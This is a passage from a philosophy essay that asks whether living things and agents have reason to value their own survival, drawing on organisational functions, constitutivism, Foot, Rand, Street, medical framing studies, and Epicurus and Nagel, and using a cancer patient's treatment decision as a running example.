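This describes quite well what eyes do, but it weakens the link between norms and existence, because a person can exist under either regime, sighted or blind. Someone blind from birth has never been in the sighted regime. To call her eyes dysfunctional, we have to compare her with other human beings, as the account does when it defines dysfunction relative to a class of systems. The standard then comes from the class, since her own existence doesn't depend on meeting it.

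### From "would cease to exist" to "ought"

The philosopher Luca Corti argued in 2023 that the central step of the organisational argument doesn't work. It is an objective fact that there would be no rain if the sun didn't warm the sea, but nobody infers that the sun ought to warm the sea. The inference from "without pumping, the body would cease to exist" to "the heart ought to pump" has the same form.

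The body produces the heart that keeps it going, whereas rain doesn't produce the sun. Corti accepts that this mutual dependence is real and matters for explaining how organisms work. But it only adds more causal facts. If the heart and the body keep each other going, each would stop without the other, but it doesn't follow that either ought to do anything.

He then considers what "exist" could mean in the argument. It might mean "come into being", so that without pumping there would be no body to produce hearts, or it might mean "last". On both readings the premise is a causal fact, whether it is applied to the heart or to the whole body.

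Some defenders describe the organisation as an abstract pattern of dependence outside time, which suggests a third reading. On this reading, a heart that didn't contribute to a body would be inconceivable as part of such an organisation, much as nobody could be a wife without a spouse. But this follows from how the defenders define their terms, and it no more sets a norm for the heart than the definition of "wife" settles how a wife ought to behave.

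Corti suggests that the argument seems convincing because we tend to assume that it is good for living things to exist. That premise would make the step to "ought" much easier. Peter McLaughlin, another philosopher of biology, makes a similar assumption when he requires a part's activity to benefit the system. But anyone who adds the premise has already assumed that existing is good, so they can't use the argument to support valuing one's own existence.

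Defenders could answer that they never meant to derive so strong an "ought". Mossio and colleagues put the word "must" in quotation marks, and say that a system's activity has an "intrinsic relevance" for the system because its existence depends on that activity. On a modest reading, "the heart ought to pump" means only that pumping counts as success for a heart in a body of this kind. Corti leaves room for something like this, since defenders could stipulate a connection between organisation and norms and justify it by how much it helps with explanation in biology.

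That would be a legitimate way to use the word, and is probably the best way to rescue the account. But biologists could stipulate other standards. A honeybee's fatal sting is a failure if success means keeping the bee alive, and a success if it means helping her colony to reproduce. The bee's existence doesn't determine which standard to use.

### Panic disorder and other things that keep themselves going

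Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, objects that the organisational account implies functions where there are none. He develops an objection that Christopher Boorse made to an earlier theory in 1976. Boorse imagined a laboratory hose that leaks a gas, which knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out is not its function.

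Requiring different contributions seems to exclude the leak, which keeps itself going in only one way. Garson therefore offers panic disorder, which has several parts. A woman feels lightheaded during yoga, takes this for a heart attack and panics. Afterwards she watches her body for odd sensations, so she notices more of them. She also avoids the posture that set off the attack, so she never learns that it is harmless. Her watchfulness, false belief and avoidance lead to further attacks, and the attacks reinforce all three.

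Each part helps to maintain the pattern in its own way, and the pattern maintains each part. On the organisational account, her watchfulness would then have the function of keeping her panic disorder going. But almost all psychiatrists describe the disorder as involving dysfunction.

A defender could say that only contributions to the whole organism count, and that panic attacks rarely help anyone survive. Garson replies that this would go against the point of the account, which is supposed to apply to systems in general. Some of its defenders have found functions in the parts of ecosystems. Garson's reply is not decisive, because defenders could give up the claim about ecosystems. They would still have to explain why the standard comes from the woman's persistence and not her disorder's. They could say that her body builds and feeds the nerve cells on which the disorder depends, whereas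 the disorder builds nothing. That difference is real, but a tumour builds a great deal and also depends on a body for its supplies.

One could also accept that the parts of panic disorder have functions for the disorder, just as the parts of viruses have functions that harm their hosts. Garson agrees that the parts of tumours have functions, because cancer cells vary and undergo selection, which can make a tumour more resistant to treatment. If panic disorder produced new variants that resisted new therapies, he would be inclined to say the same of it. But he doesn't think that a disorder keeping itself going, even in a complicated way, is enough to give its parts functions.

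Corti thinks such counterexamples arise because the step from causes to norms is missing. The example also counts against the more general idea that self-maintenance by itself makes a thing worth continuing. A therapist who cures the woman ends a pattern that had maintained itself for years, and nobody thinks its self-maintenance was even a slight reason to leave the disorder alone.

### Applying to a creature and guiding it

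Even where a norm of survival applies, it may have no effect on what a creature does. People can't see or feel dangerous levels of radiation. Walking through a contaminated building is very bad for a person's survival, but she will behave as she would in a safe building unless she has a detector or sees a warning sign.

In *Normativity, agency, and life* (2012), the philosopher James Barham distinguishes two problems. The "scope problem" is how widely in nature we can properly speak of agents that are subject to norms. The "ground problem" is how to make sense of such agents in terms of everything else we know about nature, including how a norm, which is not an ordinary physical cause, could influence what happens. Barham argues that all living things are normative agents in the proper sense. He thinks philosophers who reserve the term for humans and the higher animals rely on an outdated,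 mechanical picture of life. He leaves the ground problem for a later paper.

A computer model that Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert published in 2014 shows how a norm can apply without guiding anything. It represents a very simple metabolism, a network of chemicals that needs food to keep going. For each possible state, Barandiaran and Egbert calculated how much more food the system would need to return to a state where it can survive. The resulting map of better and worse states depends on what keeps the system going, not on anyone's preferences.

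But nothing in the model system responds to the map. Barandiaran and Egbert gave the system a separate tendency to move towards more food, which happens to lead to better states. They could have given it the opposite tendency without changing the map. They acknowledge that the norms in their model have no causal effect on the system's behaviour.

*E. coli* comes closer to being guided, since it adjusts its swimming partly in response to its own energy metabolism. A reflective agent such as the cancer patient can be guided more fully, because she can recognise that something is bad for her and avoid it for that reason.

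Dennett's remark is right only in that there are standards by which a state is good or bad for a system. Acid is in fact bad for a bacterium, because it destroys what keeps the bacterium alive. But we can apply such a standard only after choosing a system and deciding what counts as its doing well. The same drug can be bad for a tumour and good for the patient who has it. Oncologists need to know what is good for tumours in this sense so that they can destroy them.

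## Whether an agent has reason to obey its drive to survive

Suppose the cancer patient accepts everything biologists tell her about survival. She agrees that her body maintains itself, that natural selection left her with a strong wish to live, and that being alive is useful for most of what she wants to do. She asks why any of this gives her a reason to stay alive. More biology won't answer her question, since she already accepts it. Philosophers have looked for an answer in what it is to act, what it is to be a living thing, physics, and what she herself values.

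### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore gave a test for answers of this sort in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a pleasant thing is pleasant. But people who understand both words can seriously wonder whether some pleasure is good, so Moore concluded that the words differ in meaning. He expected the same result for every definition in terms of natural facts, and inferred that goodness is a simple property that no science studies.

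A patient can sensibly ask, "This treatment will keep me alive, but is that good?" If "good" just meant "keeps me alive", the question would be as silly as "This treatment will keep me alive, but will it keep me alive?" Moore made a similar point against Herbert Spencer, who thought that more evolved conduct was better conduct. Moore observed that "the survival of the fittest" means only that those fittest to survive do so, and they need not be fit for any good purpose.

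The test shows at most that "good" and "promotes survival" have different meanings. They could still pick out the same property, as "water" and "H₂O" do, even though people who understood the word "water" could once seriously wonder whether water was H₂O. So a philosopher could claim that what is good for the patient is simply what keeps her alive. But chemists had evidence for their claim, since the structure of H₂O explains how water behaves. The claim about survival would similarly have to explain why the things we count as reasons are reasons, and it does this badly, because the pain of the treatment counts against having it even if the pain won't shorten her life.

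Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, raises a new open question that goes further than Moore's. He argues that knowing what we ought to do, if this is knowledge of a fact, doesn't settle what to do. If the patient learned it was a fact that she ought to accept the treatment, she could still ask whether to accept it. If he is right, biological facts are no worse than moral facts at settling what to do, and she needs a norm that she can't coherently set aside.

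### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

Constitutivists think some norms bind agents because following them is part of being an agent. They usually compare this to building a house. If a builder asks why his house should keep out the rain, we can tell him that someone who isn't even trying to make a shelter isn't building a house. He needs no further reason to care about the rain, because he accepted that standard when he set out to build a house.

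Christine Korsgaard applies this to action in general in *Self-Constitution* (2009). When a person acts, as opposed to twitching, the whole person produces the movement, not just some impulse inside her. But she has many impulses, and she can step back from each and ask whether to follow it. To act at all, she needs principles to decide among them. By choosing according to these principles she makes herself into a single agent, which Korsgaard calls "self-constitution". Korsgaard argues, following Kant, that only principles the person could will as laws for everyone can do this, and that human beings can't avoid this standard because they can't avoid choosing.

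Korsgaard takes from Aristotle the idea that living things survive by continually making themselves. A giraffe, for instance, turns leaves into its own tissue. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she uses this idea to explain how anything can be good for anyone. Sharpening a knife makes it a better knife, but it isn't good *for* the knife. Food is good for a giraffe in a fuller sense, because the giraffe experiences the world as attractive or threatening, and these experiences mostly guide it towards what keeps it functioning. The giraffe therefore pursues its own good and suffers when it fails to get it.

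A human being also pursues her good, but she can ask whether it is worth pursuing. Korsgaard thinks that a person who decides it is treats her good as mattering absolutely, and not only to her, simply because she is a creature for whom things can go well or badly. She then has reason to promote her own good as an animal. Korsgaard adds that the same ground commits the person to caring about the good of other animals.

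On this account, the drive to survive gives the patient a possible end, and she still has to decide whether to adopt it. She has other impulses to consider, including the impulse to escape pain, and relief from pain is also part of an animal's good. So Korsgaard's argument supports staying alive to the extent that the patient's life is good for her.

Kant held that someone who kills herself to escape suffering destroys a being capable of morality and treats herself as a mere means. His argument assumes that respecting a person's rational agency requires preserving it. A patient could reject this assumption. If life-prolonging treatment would leave her too confused to make decisions, she might refuse it out of respect for her own ability to make them.

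### Could one be a "shmagent" instead?

The philosopher David Enoch raises the best-known objection to constitutivism in *Agency, shmagency* (2006). He grants that action has a constitutive aim and asks why anyone should care. He imagines a "shmagent", which lacks the aim but is otherwise as similar to an agent as possible. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that its movements don't count as actions, it can answer "So what?"

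Enoch compares this with someone who likes the look of chess pieces and moves them around for pleasure. He is breaking the rules of chess, but that is irrelevant because those rules give him a reason only if he has a reason to play. Similarly, the norms of agency would give us reasons only if we had a reason to be agents. But that reason would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism couldn't explain where all reasons come from.

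Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. Its scope is wider, since a person acts as an agent whether she is playing chess, giving it up or wondering whether to take it up. Agency is also "closed", because someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already asking for reasons and weighing them, which is what agents do. Nobody can therefore challenge agency from outside it. A creature with no interest in reasons might utter the words of Enoch's objection, but Ferrero thinks we could ignore it as we would a trained parrot.

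Enoch suggested that a person might take part in agency half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero answers that a person can do this with chess, pretending to play by making the moves without trying to win, but not with agency. Pretending is itself intentional, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would be one.

Enoch responded in *Shmagency Revisited* (in *New Waves in Metaethics*, edited by Brady, 2011). He accepts that we can't opt out of agency, but argues that being unable to help doing something is no better support for the claim that you should do it than the fact that you do it. His example is his own patriotism. He thinks patriotism is unjustified, yet the flag and the anthem move him, and he has tried and failed to stop caring how his country does in the Davis Cup. Someone who tells him "But you do care!" is right, but hasn't answered his question, which is whether he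 should care.

He also denies that constitutivists win if the sceptic has no coherent position from which to object. Suppose a philosopher writes a paper arguing that philosophers should stop writing papers. Her position is awkward, but that doesn't refute her arguments, and philosophers who write papers still have to answer them.

Enoch seems right about this, and his point also applies to survival. If the patient could never get rid of her wish to live, there might be little use in asking whether to have it, but it wouldn't follow that she should act on it.

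Constitutivists may have a better reply, which doesn't rely on agency being inescapable. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Parenthood makes this plausible, since a man who had no good reason to become a father still has reason to feed his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also defends constitutivism while denying that its norm's authority comes from agency being inescapable.

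This answers the demand for a prior reason to be an agent. However, a man who joins a criminal gang also takes on a role with standards, and few people would say that this gives him reason to beat up the gang's debtors. Constitutivists still have to show that agency is a role whose standards give reasons, as fatherhood seems to be and gang membership does not.

### Ending one's life as an agent

Even if constitutivists won this argument completely, that would do little to show that an agent has reason to survive. Enoch and Ferrero agree that a person can end her life while acting as an agent. Enoch describes this as a major move within the game of agency, not a way of refusing to play. Ferrero says that when someone deliberately gives up her agency for what she takes to be good reasons, giving it up is the culmination of an exercise of that agency.

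Ferrero does think that such a person must remain an agent for as long as it takes to carry out her decision. This is the only norm of survival that follows from his defence, and it is very weak. If the patient decides to refuse treatment for her cancer, she need only remain an agent until she has told her doctors and made sure that they will respect her choice.

A constitutivist who built survival into the aim of action would face a general difficulty that Enoch points out. The more constitutivists include in the aim that all agents supposedly share, the harder it is to believe that all agents share it, but the less they include, the fewer norms they can derive. If every action aimed at staying alive, a patient who refused treatment after months of thought wouldn't be acting at all, even though the choice was deliberate. But if action aims only at something like Korsgaard's self-constitution,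 or at making sense of oneself, as David Velleman proposes, no norm of survival follows. A woman who has always put her independence first, for example, may make more sense to herself by refusing treatment.

A constitutivist might say that survival is a standard of success for agents whether or not they care about it. An agent could then act without aiming to survive. Enoch mentions playing chess with his daughter and not caring who wins. He is surely still playing chess, although winning is the standard of success in the game. The constitutivist would still need to explain why someone who doesn't care about meeting a standard has reason to meet it.

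### Foot on good roots and good people

Being a living thing might give the patient a reason to stay alive, even if being an agent doesn't. Peter Geach helped make this answer possible in 1956, when he objected that Moore had treated "good" as if its meaning didn't depend on the noun it describes. What makes something good usually depends on what kind of thing it is. Anyone who knows what knives are for knows that a knife that cuts well is a good one.

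Philippa Foot extended this idea to plants, animals and people in *Natural Goodness* (2001). As Moosavi explains in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Foot starts from the kind of statement heard in nature documentaries, such as "bobcats breed in the spring". The philosopher Michael Thompson had pointed out that these statements can be true despite exceptions and aren't statistical. They describe how a kind of creature lives, and they let us infer that something is wrong with a bobcat that doesn't breed in the spring.

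Foot counts only those features that play a part in the creature's way of life. A peacock needs its bright tail to attract mates, so a dull tail is a defect. She supposed that the blue patch on a blue tit's head had no such role. (Biologists have since found that the patch reflects ultraviolet light and that blue tits seem to use it in choosing mates. Moosavi's general claim that science matters to these judgements seems right.)

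The life of a plant or animal consists roughly of maintaining itself and reproducing, so an animal that did nothing to stay alive would be defective, like an oak with shallow roots. Foot doesn't make survival the final standard for human beings, so it doesn't follow that a person with no wish to live is defective too. She denies that choosing to have no children must be a defect in a person, and she admires a farm boy from the Sudetenland whom the Nazis executed in 1944 because he refused to join the SS. She thinks it matters most whether people recognise good reasons and act on them.

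Foot's answer to the patient therefore depends on the premise that how human beings live determines what counts as good reasoning for them. Without this premise, the patient could agree that her indifference to life was a defect, as short-sightedness is, and still ask why that should affect her decision. The premise lets Foot reply that the patient is asking for a reason beyond the standards of human reasoning, and that there are no such reasons.

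Moosavi argues that Foot's followers face a dilemma about what sets the human standard. If biology sets it, the result may conflict with our moral judgements, and critics cite disputed research suggesting that infanticide and hostility to strangers have been adaptive. If considered moral judgement sets it, Foot's followers need to show that the standard is still a natural one. By a standard of survival and reproduction, the farm boy should have joined the SS. We can avoid this conclusion by saying that a good human being will sometimes die rather than do wrong. But then we have already judged what is worth dying for, and our answer to the patient rests on that judgement, not on biology.

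### Survival as the only ultimate end

In *Survival is the Ultimate End*, Ho (2017) thinks that Foot was wrong to tie the good of a living thing to its species. If a rabbit grew wings that helped it find food faster, the wings would be good for it even though it no longer lived as rabbits do. Ho argues that biologists work out what is normal for a species by first seeing which individuals do well, so what is normal for the species can't explain what doing well is.

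Ho proposes instead that every living thing's only ultimate end is its own survival, not reproduction or helping others. Ho uses "survival" to mean the process of self-sustenance that underlies whatever form a life takes, not bare subsistence. If Ho is right, the honeybee that dies for her colony gains nothing that is good for her, and it seems to follow that the patient should take the extra year unless the treatment damages her capacity to sustain herself.

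Mrs Muff's wings don't show that survival is what matters, since finding food faster would also help her to raise more young or have a more pleasant life. Ho needs a separate argument to rule out other ends. Part of that argument is that only living things have ends they ought to realise, so a norm requiring a living thing to die would require it to "defy the very source of normativity". But a norm can require someone to end the condition that makes it apply. For example, guests ought to go home at a reasonable hour, and this norm applies to them only while they are guests.

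Ho also assumes from the outset that living things have at least one end that it is normative for them to realise. This is fair in an argument with Foot, who shares the assumption, but the patient questions it when she asks why she should do what she is built to do.

### Rand and Nozick

The novelist Ayn Rand did try to argue for this assumption, in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961). She defined a value as something that one acts to gain or keep, and then reasoned roughly as follows:

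1. Something can have values only if it faces alternatives, so that its actions make a difference to it.
2. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it.
3. So it is life that makes values possible.
4. So an organism's own life is its standard of value.

To support the first two steps, she imagined an immortal robot that nothing could damage or change. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so nothing could be good or bad for it. For human beings, she thought the standard was the life proper to a rational being, which involves more than staying alive. As Ho points out, this brings her closer to Foot.

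In *On the Randian Argument* (1971), Robert Nozick objects mainly to the last step of Rand's argument. Even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is itself a value, let alone the standard for all the others. Something can be necessary for a value without being valuable. For example, nobody can recover from an illness without having been ill, but the value of recovering doesn't make it worth falling ill. Rand's argument needs the premise that whatever makes values possible is the standard of value, and this premise seems false. Rand's definition of value also causes trouble, because if a person acts to bring about her own death, the definition makes death one of her values.

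Rand's defenders can point to a later essay, *Causality Versus Duty*, where she writes that ethics guides a person who has chosen to live. This avoids Nozick's objection, because it relies on the person's choice to live rather than on a requirement to value living. But the patient is asking whether to make that choice, and on this reading Rand's ethics applies only to people who have already made it.

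### Drawing ethics from physics

Deriving an "ought" from physics requires a further premise. Physical laws may look like a firmer basis for ethics than choices because they apply to everyone, but gravity also applies to everyone and gives nobody a reason to fall. The further premise is easy to miss in the following three arguments.

Some people who write about AI argue that an active inference agent must, by construction, want to go on existing, since all its actions gather evidence for a model on which it exists. This argument first infers what the agent wants from what a model predicts. As the example of the animal that preferred deadly cold illustrates, that inference fails unless the modeller puts a preference for survival into the model. A defender could reply that an agent that wants to exist will also want to keep wanting to, which may often be true but assumes that the agent wants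 to exist. And even if every such agent did, Enoch could object, as he did about patriotism, that wanting something doesn't show that one should.

*Epistemological and Ethical Implications of the Free Energy Principle* (Özkural, 2019), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, attempts a complete ethics. It confuses variational with thermodynamic free energy, and so claims that organisms must minimise the energy they live on, but its ethical argument can be stated without this mistake. According to the argument, survival is the "universal goal" of every agent and every group. Groups whose members live in symbiosis, exchanging benefits, are fitter than groups full of parasites, so symbiosis is better than parasitism. By the same reasoning, slavery is wrong because it produces worse outcomes for the society as a whole.

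Özkural moves from fact to "ought" when he treats whatever makes a group fitter as right. If a slave-owning society outlasted all its free neighbours, most people would still call its slavery wrong, so they don't think slavery is wrong because it lowers fitness. The argument also gives no reason to side with a group against its parasites. If survival is a universal goal, it is a tapeworm's goal as much as its host's. Özkural complains that utilitarians never explain which kind of utility we should choose, but a similar complaint applies to his choice of fitness.

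Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, favours developing AI and other technology as fast as possible. Its founders appealed to thermodynamics, particularly England's work on dissipation. They claimed that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more free energy, and that we should help this process along. Their argument gives the patient no reason to stay alive, because they profess no special loyalty to biological life, let alone to any one person.

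The accelerationists' factual claim goes beyond England's result, which doesn't imply that matter always moves towards greater dissipation. Even if the universe did have such a tendency, the accelerationists would still need the premise that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards. Few people accept that premise in other cases. Epidemics tend to spread and buildings tend to fall down, and we employ doctors and builders to prevent it. A government that slowed down AI would not break any law of physics. One can argue that faster progress would make people richer or healthier, but that argument depends on the value of wealth and health, not on thermodynamics.

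### Street's alternative

All these answers try to give the patient a reason that doesn't depend on what she happens to value. Sharon Street thinks there are no such reasons and that we don't need them. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), she defends what she calls the "practical standpoint" version of constructivism, on which a claim about a person's reasons is true if it follows from her standpoint as someone who already values certain things, given the facts about her situation. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, similarly describe the core idea as the view that our practical commitments as agents determine which claims about what we ought to do are true.

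Korsgaard is a constructivist too, but of the Kantian kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls the most ambitious. Kantians think that being a rational agent commits a person to certain moral requirements, whatever she desires. Street, a Humean constructivist, thinks that rational agency alone commits a person to almost nothing of substance, and that what she has reason to do depends on the values she starts with.

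So if the patient values her life, or values meeting her grandchild and must live another year to do so, she has reason to want that year. This reason needs no further justification from biology or physics. She can still be mistaken about her reasons, as she was when she wanted the year to write a book but the treatment would have kept her from writing it.

This doesn't make every strong urge a reason. Enoch's patriotism moves him, but he judges it to be unjustified, so from his own standpoint he may have no reason to care about the tennis. We should think about the drive to survive in the same way. If the patient is terrified of death but has concluded that the extra year would be worthless to her, the terror doesn't by itself give her a reason to take the treatment. The drive gives her a reason only if she values living longer, or if ignoring it would deprive her of something else she values,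 such as peace of mind.

Moore's question also applies to Street's view. The patient might say, "It follows from everything I value that I should accept the treatment, but should I?" Street can ask what standpoint she is speaking from. If it is her own, she has already answered the question. If she is setting aside all her values at once, she has nothing left with which to assess an answer. This is a good reply if reasons depend on what people value, but someone who believes in reasons that hold regardless of anyone's values will say that the patient is asking about those.

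Street accepts that, on her view, there could be a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torturing people above everything else and had most reason to do it. Many philosophers reject this verdict and conclude that some reasons don't depend on the agent's values. The parallel case for survival is a person who, after full and consistent reflection, places no value on her own life or on anything she could do with it. Street has to say that this person has no reason to go on living for her own sake. This is easier to accept than the verdict on Caligula, since he harms other people, but some religious believers and Kantians would reject it.

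Another objection concerns people whose values conflict. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that if an agent's judgements contradict one another, Street's view implausibly implies that she has no reason for any of her options. Suppose the patient judges both that another year would be worth any amount of pain and that no treatment this painful could be worth having. It would be very odd to conclude that she has no reason to accept the treatment and no reason to refuse it. The paper considers and rejects several solutions. Street might reply that such direct contradictions are rare, and that people usually give up one of the judgements when they notice the clash. This helps with most patients, but perhaps not with someone who remains torn after thinking as hard as she can.

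Depression makes it important to distinguish what a person values from what she feels during an episode. Someone who is severely depressed may sincerely say that nothing in her life is worth anything, and say the opposite when she recovers. Street need not accept that the first statement settles what reasons she has. The illness may have hidden what she cares about, or led her to believe that her friends would be better off without her, which is a false belief about other people. Her standpoint includes values that she can't feel at present, and these may give her strong reasons to stay alive and get help.

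## When valuing one's own survival is a bias

Even if a patient's reasons depend on what she values, her wish to live can involve a mistake. She might overestimate the chance that a treatment will work. She might accept an operation when her doctor tells her how many people survive it, but refuse it when he tells her how many die. Or she might know her odds and choose consistently, but be willing to go through almost anything for another year.

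A person who overrates her chances of survival violates the standard of truth, since evidence can show that her belief is wrong. If she chooses differently when the odds are the same, she violates the standard of consistency. If giving survival great weight is also a mistake, it must be a failure to respond properly to reasons, and only this last charge is seriously disputed.

### Mistaken odds

Suppose the patient thinks the treatment has a 60 per cent chance of giving her an extra year, but the evidence supports only 20 per cent. Suppose also that she values the year at 10 and the burden of treatment at minus 3, and bears that burden whether or not the treatment works. Then the treatment is worth having only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent. She accepts it because of her false belief, but by her own values she should refuse.

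If the year counts as 20 instead, the threshold falls to 15 per cent, and she should accept at either estimate. Her belief is just as wrong, but correcting it wouldn't change her choice. A doctor who gives her the right figure has not shown that she values the year too much.

Errors like hers are common. In 2012 the oncologist Jane Weeks and colleagues found that 69 per cent of patients with advanced lung cancer, and 81 per cent of those with advanced bowel cancer, did not report understanding that their chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them. The wish to live may explain some of these answers, but so may doctors who avoid giving bad news.

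### Ninety survivors or ten deaths

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all live through the treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five years. Amos Tversky, who worked on the study, later published these figures with Daniel Kahneman.

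Other participants read the same figures stated as deaths, with 10 of 100 people dying during surgery or soon after it and none dying during radiation therapy. With the survival wording, 18 per cent chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent with the mortality wording. Physicians were no more consistent. According to *Puzzle Surgery or Radiation*, which retells Kahneman's account, 84 per cent of them chose surgery when they read about survival and 50 per cent when they read about deaths.

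Few researchers have fully repeated this design, but a Canadian team found the same basic effect in 1985, when it asked 208 visitors to a cancer institute's open day and 216 nursing students about drug treatments. The respondents' preferences depended on the wording, mainly on whether the description contained the word "survive".

The survival wording made people more willing to choose surgery, which carries the risk of dying immediately, so thinking about survival does not simply make people cautious. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls this the reverse of the usual framing effect, in which people avoid risks when they read about gains and take them when they read about losses.

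A patient who switches in this way has made a mistake, unless she learned something from the wording. If her doctor says "90 per cent survive", she may reasonably take him to be recommending the operation. Otherwise the two descriptions are equivalent, and her choice should not depend on which one she hears. But we can't tell from the inconsistency which choice is right, so it doesn't show that she values survival too much. She may just as well value it too little when she hears about deaths.

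### Can the weight itself be wrong?

People who understand their odds still differ in how much they would give up to live longer. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981), in *Speech and survival*, interviewed 12 firefighters and 25 executives, all healthy, about cancer of the larynx. Surgery offers better odds of survival but takes away normal speech. Radiation usually preserves speech, but 30 to 40 per cent of patients are alive after three years. About a fifth of the volunteers would have chosen radiation to keep their voices.

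People also care about when they might die. In *Fallacy of the five-year survival in lung cancer* (1978), the same researchers found that patients with operable lung cancer were very reluctant to risk immediate death. For several of them, radiation seemed the better choice even though surgery might offer a longer life expectancy.

The researchers treated such preferences as something a good decision should reflect. A firefighter can use expected utility theory, as the 1981 study did, to find the treatment that fits the value he puts on his voice, but the theory doesn't determine what that value should be. To show that someone gives survival too much weight, we need an argument about what survival is worth.

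### Epicurus and Nagel

Around 300 BC, the Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation. Death ends sensation, so he concluded that it is nothing to us. He added that by the time death arrives, we no longer exist.

Epicurus's argument is about being dead. It doesn't deny that dying can hurt or that the patient's family will grieve. But if it is sound, she has no reason to fear being dead, and it would be wrong for her to endure a painful treatment just to put it off. Epicurus didn't think a wise person would be eager to die. He compared life to food, where we choose the most pleasant meal over the largest. But it is hard to see why the patient should want even a pleasant extra year if missing it would be no loss to her.

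In his 1970 essay "Death", Thomas Nagel rejects the premise about sensation. If a man's friends despise him behind his back, he is badly off even if he never finds out. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind his condition, but something terrible has happened to him. To see why, we have to compare his life with the one he could have had. Death is bad in the same way, because it deprives people of life they would otherwise have had.

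An Epicurean can answer that the betrayed man and the injured man still exist, so someone suffers the misfortune, whereas it is unclear when the person who dies would suffer death. Nagel replies that a misfortune need not have a date, since it may consist in the difference between a person's actual history and what was possible for her. This seems right, because if we accepted Epicurus' premise, we would have to say that the betrayal does the man no harm.

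On Nagel's view, how much the patient would lose by dying now depends on what the year would have held. She would lose a great deal if she would have met her grandchild, but almost nothing if she would have been unconscious throughout. Nagel remarks that most people would be indifferent between dying at once and falling into a coma that ended in death twenty years later. But he thinks experience has some value beyond the good things in it, so a life can be worth living even when its pains somewhat outweigh its pleasures. That gives limited support to a patient who wants another year but can't say what for, and none to a patient who would give up anything for more years in a permanent coma.

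### The time before we were born

The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, pointed out that nobody is distressed about the endless time before they were born. He thought the time after death would be just like it, and so should not distress us either.

Nagel first answered that the patient could live longer than she will, but couldn't have been born much earlier, because that person would have been someone else. So death deprives her of time that could have been hers, while her late birth does not. He was not fully satisfied with this answer, because Robert Nozick had suggested imagining that people develop from spores that exist for thousands of years before they hatch. These people could have hatched much earlier, but we might still expect them to regret an early death more than a late hatching.

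*Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee, 2020) describes a 1984 example of Derek Parfit's that suggests a different explanation. You wake up in hospital, and the nurse can't remember which patient you are. Either you had a ten-hour painful operation yesterday, or you will have a one-hour painful operation tomorrow. Parfit claims that people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, even though it means more pain in their lives as a whole. They similarly prefer their pleasures to be in the future. If we generally care more about the future than the past, that could explain why we mind not existing after we die more than not existing before we were born.

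But this explanation doesn't justify the difference. Some philosophers call the preference a temporal bias, and Parfit thought we would be better off without it. As people age, they have less to look forward to and more to look back on, and someone who cared equally about both would find growing old less sad.

Suppose the patient, at 70, came to care about her past as much as her future. She might be less unhappy about dying, since the 70 good years behind her would count as much as 70 years ahead. She would still have reason to want the extra year, because the treatment can add a year at the end of her life and nothing can add one at the beginning. Lucretius's comparison is therefore a better argument against dreading death than against accepting treatment.

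### Do we overrate our lives?

If the value of a year depends on what it contains, a person could overvalue survival by overrating her life. David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that nearly everyone overrates their life. He cites psychological research suggesting that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt when their circumstances get worse, and judge their lives by comparison with other people's. When people judge by comparison, they overlook the bad things common to all lives, such as frequent tiredness and discomfort. Metzinger's thought experiment about a superintelligence relies on a similar claim.

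These effects show at most that people rate their lives too highly, not that their lives are bad. If the patient rates her life at 8 out of 10 and the true figure is 6, she is too optimistic but is still right to value her life. Benatar needs separate evidence about how large the error is.

Adaptation may also improve a person's life, not just their opinion of it. A man who goes blind may be miserable for a year, then learn to get around, make new friends and enjoy himself again. If he now says his life is good, the simplest explanation is that it is. Benatar could reply that the man has merely lowered his standards. This surely happens in some cases, as when a prisoner becomes grateful for small comforts, but we have to examine each case to find out.

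Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing, and requires much stronger reasons for ending a life than for declining to create one. He therefore doesn't conclude that people should generally want to die. Even if he is right about how people rate their lives, the patient may have good reason to accept the treatment.

### What the Darwinian dilemma threatens

A different kind of doubt concerns where the judgement came from. Street aims her argument about natural selection, known as the Darwinian dilemma, at people who believe that some truths about value hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If selection had no connection with such truths, she thinks, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it led us to them, like reaching Bermuda in a boat steered only by the wind and tides.

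Street asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like social insects. We might then have cared intensely about the community and valued our own survival only so far as it was useful to others. A reflective honeybee might find it obvious that she should sting an intruder and die. If there were an independent truth about how much one's own survival matters, the patient and the bee could not both be right, yet evolution would explain the confidence of each in the same kind of way.

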